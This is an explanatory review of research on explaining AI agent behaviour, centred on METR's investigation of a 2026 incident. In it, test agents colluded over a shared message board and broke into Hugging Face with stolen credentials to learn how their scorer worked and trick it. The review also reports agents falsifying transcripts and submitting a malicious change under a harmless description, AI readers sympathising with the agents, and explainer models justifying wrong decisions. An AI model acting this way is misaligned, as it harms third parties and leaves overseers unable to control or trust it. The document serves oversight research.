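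*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this kind of explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will respond to a changed prompt. The researchers collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, edited the prompts and measured the results. An AI predictor then judged whether each edit would change the behaviour. It was no more accurate with any of three tools that read activations than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Most of these behaviours were simple, so the tools might do better on more complicated ones.

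Researchers could predict which change to the web agent's prompt would stop it from inventing a search box, then test the prediction by adding a search box to the list, rewording the task, or removing an earlier search from the history. The probe could score each edited prompt, but someone would first have to think of the edits. Repeating the experiment on larger models and other errors would show how widely these difficulties occur. Aghzal and colleagues expect them in coding agents, tool-using agents and robots too, but they tested only one model, with seven billion parameters, on one kind of error.

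## The Hugging Face attack: reconstructing the motives of hundreds of agents

Aghzal and colleagues could edit the web agent's prompt and rerun the agent as often as they liked, but investigators of a real incident may have only the records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The most detailed attempt to explain why is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint project with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The investigators could not rerun the main model, so they inferred the agents' motives from what hundreds of them wrote and did, and in what order.

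### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a target program through a specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

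According to early reports, the agents broke in "to steal solutions" to the test (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*) and were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets (Fortune, 2026). METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could trick the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to find out how the scorer works.

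### Six days of reading

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million message board entries, most of which were fragments of files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens.

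The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people, then rated the passages it found and wrote reports on them. The investigators also read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but an AI had usually picked out those parts.

OpenAI first provided transcripts that matched signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set was much more complete. The investigators found a definite or likely author for 99 of 100 randomly drawn messages. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every case METR found was a small, obvious test.

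All the agents in this analysis had used the message board. Without a comparison group of agents that never found it, the transcripts can't show how much the board changed the agents' behaviour.

### A false belief about the scorer

The best evidence for METR's conclusion is that the agents already had the flags. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked out a general way to produce them within four hours. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had been instructed that other approaches would fail, and they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI did not do.

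This belief explains some otherwise puzzling behaviour. Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen the flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it. Some risked failing their own task so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that only wanted the flag would have had no reason to warn others or take that risk.

The order of events also supports METR's conclusion:

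| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board and, finding its task impossible, asks for ideas |
| Within hours | Agents work out how to produce the flag for any task |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | The same agent looks for a way into a restricted Hugging Face dataset |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | Another agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | That agent obtains data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others soon join in |
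| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many runs end at once, for unknown reasons |

METR had to estimate many of these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. Errors could reach several hours where an agent had rarely seen a clock.

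But the agents may have first turned to Hugging Face to look for answers. OpenAI writes in its technical report that they first tried to fetch material related to their tasks from Hugging Face on 8 July, the day the main board began. The restricted dataset contained another model's attempts at a similar test, which could have revealed solutions, scoring details or both.

An agent that had the flags would also still want a working break-in through the intended vulnerability if it expected the scorer to check its method. ExploitGym's developers estimate that no such break-in exists for 30% to 40% of its targets, and many agents on the board were confident that they had one of these targets. METR's argument is strongest for those agents, since an agent with a solvable task could have wanted both a solution and information about the scorer.

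### Counting motives

To see how common each motive was, the investigators had AI readers examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
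| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two motives, so these counts don't show which mattered more. The AI readers also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The gap is large, but moving 15 agents from the first group to the second would eliminate it. METR had no time to check the labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how scoring worked.

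One of the attack's main coordinators, for example, wrote in its reasoning that it hoped to find earlier agents' logs "for exact task". That sounds more like a search for a solution, but the agent also wrote that the logs might help others. METR observes that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something useful.

The 100 agents are also not independent evidence, because they had access to the same messages and most ran on the same model. If one influential agent wrote that Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked, many others could have repeated this in their own reasoning. The count would then measure how far the idea had spread, but not how many agents joined because of it.

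### What a list of factors would have shown

An analyst looking only at the agents' prompts and setting would have found that many tasks were impossible, the instructions ruled out other methods, some agents had enough budget to run for days, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. These factors would help predict that agents would try to cheat, but not that hundreds of them would attack the same company on the same morning.

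The agents' original instructions were the same before and after the breakthrough on 11 July, but the information on the board had changed. Once an agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Some of the agents that joined had been using the board for hours, so new arrivals can't explain the whole rise.

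Feature attribution could help here if it covered an agent's full history. For an agent that had just joined, it would probably give a high score to the message announcing the breakthrough. But another agent wrote that message, and we would need to know why. Tang and colleagues traced influence backwards through one conversation, whereas here we have to trace it from one agent's history into another's. METR did this by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. It traced the announcement back to the agent that found the credentials, and from there to the board's founder, which had asked for them because of the restricted dataset.

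The trail doesn't show that the founder was essential. Agents had set up a different message board about five hours earlier, so they would probably have found some way to communicate without the founder's. The agent called 38148c, which found both the credentials and the first way in, may have been harder to replace. Without it, another agent might have found them a day later or not at all.

Orders seem to have mattered less than shared information. One agent, known to the others as PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, but only a quarter of the agents in the sample gave an assignment as a reason for joining. Agents also took each other's participation as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then noted "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. The investigators found one agent that called the activity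 malicious and stayed out.

### No model to rerun

All of this relies heavily on reasons that the agents wrote down, and the resampled blackmail runs showed that such reasons can have little effect on behaviour. The agents don't seem to have disguised their reasoning on purpose. A search for agents planning to manipulate their own chains of thought found none, and at least some seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't see their reasoning. The reasons they wrote down could still be rationalisations, even if the agents gave them sincerely.

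Researchers could test METR's explanation by correcting the agents' false belief. They could restore an agent to the moment before it joined the attack, tell it that nobody will check how it obtained the flag, and run it from there many times. If METR is right, the agent should submit the flag and stop in most runs. Researchers could also tell the agent that Hugging Face holds solutions but no information about the scorer, or the reverse, and compare how often it joins.

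Nobody could run these tests on the main model during the investigation, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and even its own researchers had lost access. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it powered only about 5% of the agents and might have acted for different reasons. Researchers would also need a simulated Hugging Face and a copy of the message board. They could freeze the board to test one agent at a time, but this would leave out how the agents influenced one another. If they let all the agents run, small differences early on could make the whole group behave differently.

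The agents' behaviour is a weaker substitute for these tests. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets and assigned other agents to look for a link. After they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if its stated reason was real, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

### AI readers that take the agent's side

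The AI readers made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which is a more worrying problem for a study of motives.

For example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. METR saw no sign that either reader was lying but couldn't rule out deliberate deception, particularly since Sol had taken part in the attack.

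This bias weakens some findings more than others. The investigators could check an estimated time against a known one, or a message against the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They could not check in this way that agents rarely tried to deceive people, a finding that relies on AI readers recognising deception. An AI reader also judged the primary motives, but it is less clear which one a sympathetic reader would favour, since neither is innocent.

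*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) reports a similar problem in a much simpler setting. The researchers had three older language models explain the decisions of an agent that adjusts electricity generation to match German demand. For each model, they chose 20 decisions in which the agent moved generation the wrong way even though its planner had rated an option in the opposite direction more highly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 decisions, and Gemini justified 19. The explanations quoted the right figures but presented the mistakes as sensible choices, for example as ways to keep costs down.

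The prompt partly accounts for these rates. The researchers asked why the agent had chosen the action, which implies that there was a good reason, and did not try a neutral question. They also kept no clear record of how they selected the cases, and they say the rates don't carry over to other settings. METR's readers were searching for particular behaviours, not defending decisions, so 80% to 95% is not an estimate of their error rate.

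Explainers can also repeat false information from the records they read. When Raval and colleagues fed the agent false demand readings, none of the 30 explanations from that period included any doubt about them. The false readings may have been too close to the real ones to detect. The researchers did not test larger errors or compare the models with a simple automatic check.

For the Hugging Face transcripts, people could label the motives of a few dozen agents without seeing the AI's labels, reading only the passages around the moment each agent joined. A model from another company could then label the same passages. If the people and both models agreed, the 60% figure would be much more convincing.

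### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates, and the investigation covered only seven agreed questions. OpenAI added one of these, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

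Critics objected that the team was too small and had too little time for such a large incident. Some argued that an investigation can't be independent when the company controls access and can redact the result. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges knowing that its report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them far more data after they pointed out gaps.

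The limit on dates matters most for explaining motives, because the agents' habits began before the incident. According to OpenAI, agents started leaving each other messages in the software store in May, and the main model was in training while such a message board existed. That month, during another training run, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed used a user's exposed credentials to search for it on Hugging Face. A researcher also told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases.

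By July, the model may already have learned to look for other agents and outside sources when it was stuck. The agents' false belief about the scorer could explain what they hoped to find at Hugging Face, and training could explain why so many were willing to break in. To test this, investigators would need the training records and earlier versions of the model, to see whether versions from before May behave differently when they find a message board.
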